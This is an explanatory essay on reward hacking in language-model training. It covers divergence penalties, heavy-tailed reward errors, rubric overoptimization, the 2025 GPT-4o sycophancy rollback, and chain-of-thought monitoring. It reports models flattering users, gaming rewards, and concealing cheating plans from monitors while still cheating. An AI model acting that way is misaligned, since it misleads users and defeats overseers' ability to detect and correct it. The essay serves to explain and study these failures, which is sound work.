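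The gain grows very slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40 percent. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of divergence grows with log M, so a developer with more data can optimize only slightly harder.

Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a chatbot. Their comparisons came from a model, not from people. More data can't correct a bias that the raters share, such as a liking for flattery, just as surveying more patients can't correct a bias that the patients share.

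Rewards based on rubrics show the same rise and fall in actual training. In *Rubric Dropout*, a model trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2 percent on a separate medical test around step 240. Its result on that test then declined while its score on the training measure rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Stopping at step 240 would have avoided the decline, but a developer who sees only the reward cannot tell that the peak has passed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) decided when to stop by using a detector of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of errors in the reward. This produced a better chatbot than a standard reward model with a divergence penalty. The test used Llama 2, a 2023 model, with GPT-4 as judge, so it is only modest evidence for current systems.

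### Do developers still use the penalty?

Many projects that train models on mathematics and programming have dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, leaves it out because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The system's reward comes from checking the final answer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists several other projects that omitted the penalty and two that kept it and also reported substantial gains. In one project, the penalty held the model so close to its starting point that its results on a mathematics competition stopped improving.

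Dropping the penalty fits the economic model if the measure is good, but developers want more than a correct final answer. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty in models that reason about images. Models trained without it learned faster at first and did better on reasoning tests, but consistently worse on general tests.

As a compromise, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends keeping the penalty but periodically replacing the starting model with a recent version of the trained one. The model can then keep learning, but after enough resets nothing limits how far it ends up from the original.

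Another approach is to steer training away from places where the reward is likely to be wrong. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that errors in the reward often form sharp peaks. For example, an AI judge might give a wrong answer a high score only when it has a particular format. Their method discourages training from settling where small changes to the model would sharply alter its reward, and it outperformed the divergence penalty in several experiments. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't address errors that are broad and flat. A general preference for agreeable answers could well be an error of that kind.

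### A small drift can be enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a divergence penalty can also fail completely. The paper treats the reward as true quality plus an error. Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme ones are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. If the reward has errors like this, a chatbot can earn an enormous average reward while staying very close to the starting model and giving answers no better than that model's.

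If one answer in a million gets 1,000 points by mistake and the chatbot learns to give such answers 1 percent of the time, its average reward rises by about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. That is less than the 0.19 produced by picking the better of two ordinary answers. If an even rarer answer, one in 10 billion, gets 100,000 points, the chatbot can gain the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.001, so a stricter penalty on divergence would favor the rarer and more extreme mistake.

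If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty leads to better answers. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two small reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests the errors are too. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores and found none that a chatbot could exploit easily. However, they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice, and future reward models could have heavier tails.

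A cap on the reward rules out this kind of failure, but it doesn't prevent the ordinary rise and fall. That happened in the medical training above, even though a rubric score can't exceed 100 percent.

### When users' ratings entered the reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and gave users' satisfaction a larger role in its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

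OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If ratings make up 20 percent of the combined score, the honest answer comes out 0.4 points ahead. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering answer comes out 0.2 points ahead.

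OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard against flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had added to the reward.

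OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block a release over behavior problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

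OpenAI still called user ratings "often useful", and none of these changes committed it to stop using them as a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, according to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. The episode doesn't show whether he was right, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with and without the ratings. No major developer seems to have said in 2026 how much its users' ratings count in training.

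### Signals that nobody rewards

England's health service kept surveying patients after it stopped paying GPs for the results. Developers can likewise measure something during training without including it in the reward. The most important example is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A model that is about to cheat on a task often writes there that it will, and a monitor can read it.

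Rewarding a clean chain of thought could make it unreliable as evidence. In the OpenAI experiments on coding tests, Bowen Baker and colleagues also tried penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating. With enough training, the model stopped mentioning its plan but still cheated.

In September 2026, OpenAI published training guidelines that address this. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they advise developers to penalize cheating but not to let automated graders see the chain of thought. Keeping it from graders is hard to ensure, because they had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence on whether the accidental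 scoring had made the models harder to monitor.

A monitoring signal still influences training if developers act on it, but the effect depends heavily on how they act. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, five of which cheat, and a monitor catches four of the five. Discarding those four leaves six versions, one of which cheats. With only ten candidates to choose from, the developer was unlikely to find one unusually good at evading the monitor. Training a model against the monitor would search through far more possibilities and could produce a model that is.

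### Where the comparison with institutions fails

A weak incentive that would barely affect a lecturer can change a model substantially, because training applies it far more often. A lecturer with 200 students a year collects at most 6,000 ratings in a 30-year career. A training run that scores 500 answers at each step reaches that number at step 12, and the rubric training described above lasted 600 steps. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of training would about quadruple it.

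Unlike nurses and teachers, a model has no professional norms separate from its training. It has habits from earlier training, but further training can overwrite them. The divergence penalty is the closest substitute, but it preserves bad habits as well as good ones, and the developer sets its strength.

Developers can undo a mistake more quickly than institutions can. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, whereas CMS took almost three years to phase out its pain questions. Developers can also train the same model with and without a remedy and compare the results, a kind of test that institutions rarely managed. But restoring an old version doesn't undo what users did on bad advice, and one faulty model can reach many people at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

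Competition may also discourage developers from easing the pressure, though they don't always give in to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that new safety requirements have slowed its releases and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions concerned safety in general. Flattery is a harder case because users may prefer a chatbot that flatters them. When CMS reduced the weight of members' experience in its star ratings, the change applied to every insurer at once, whereas a developer that stops optimizing for approval may be acting alone and could lose users to a more flattering rival.
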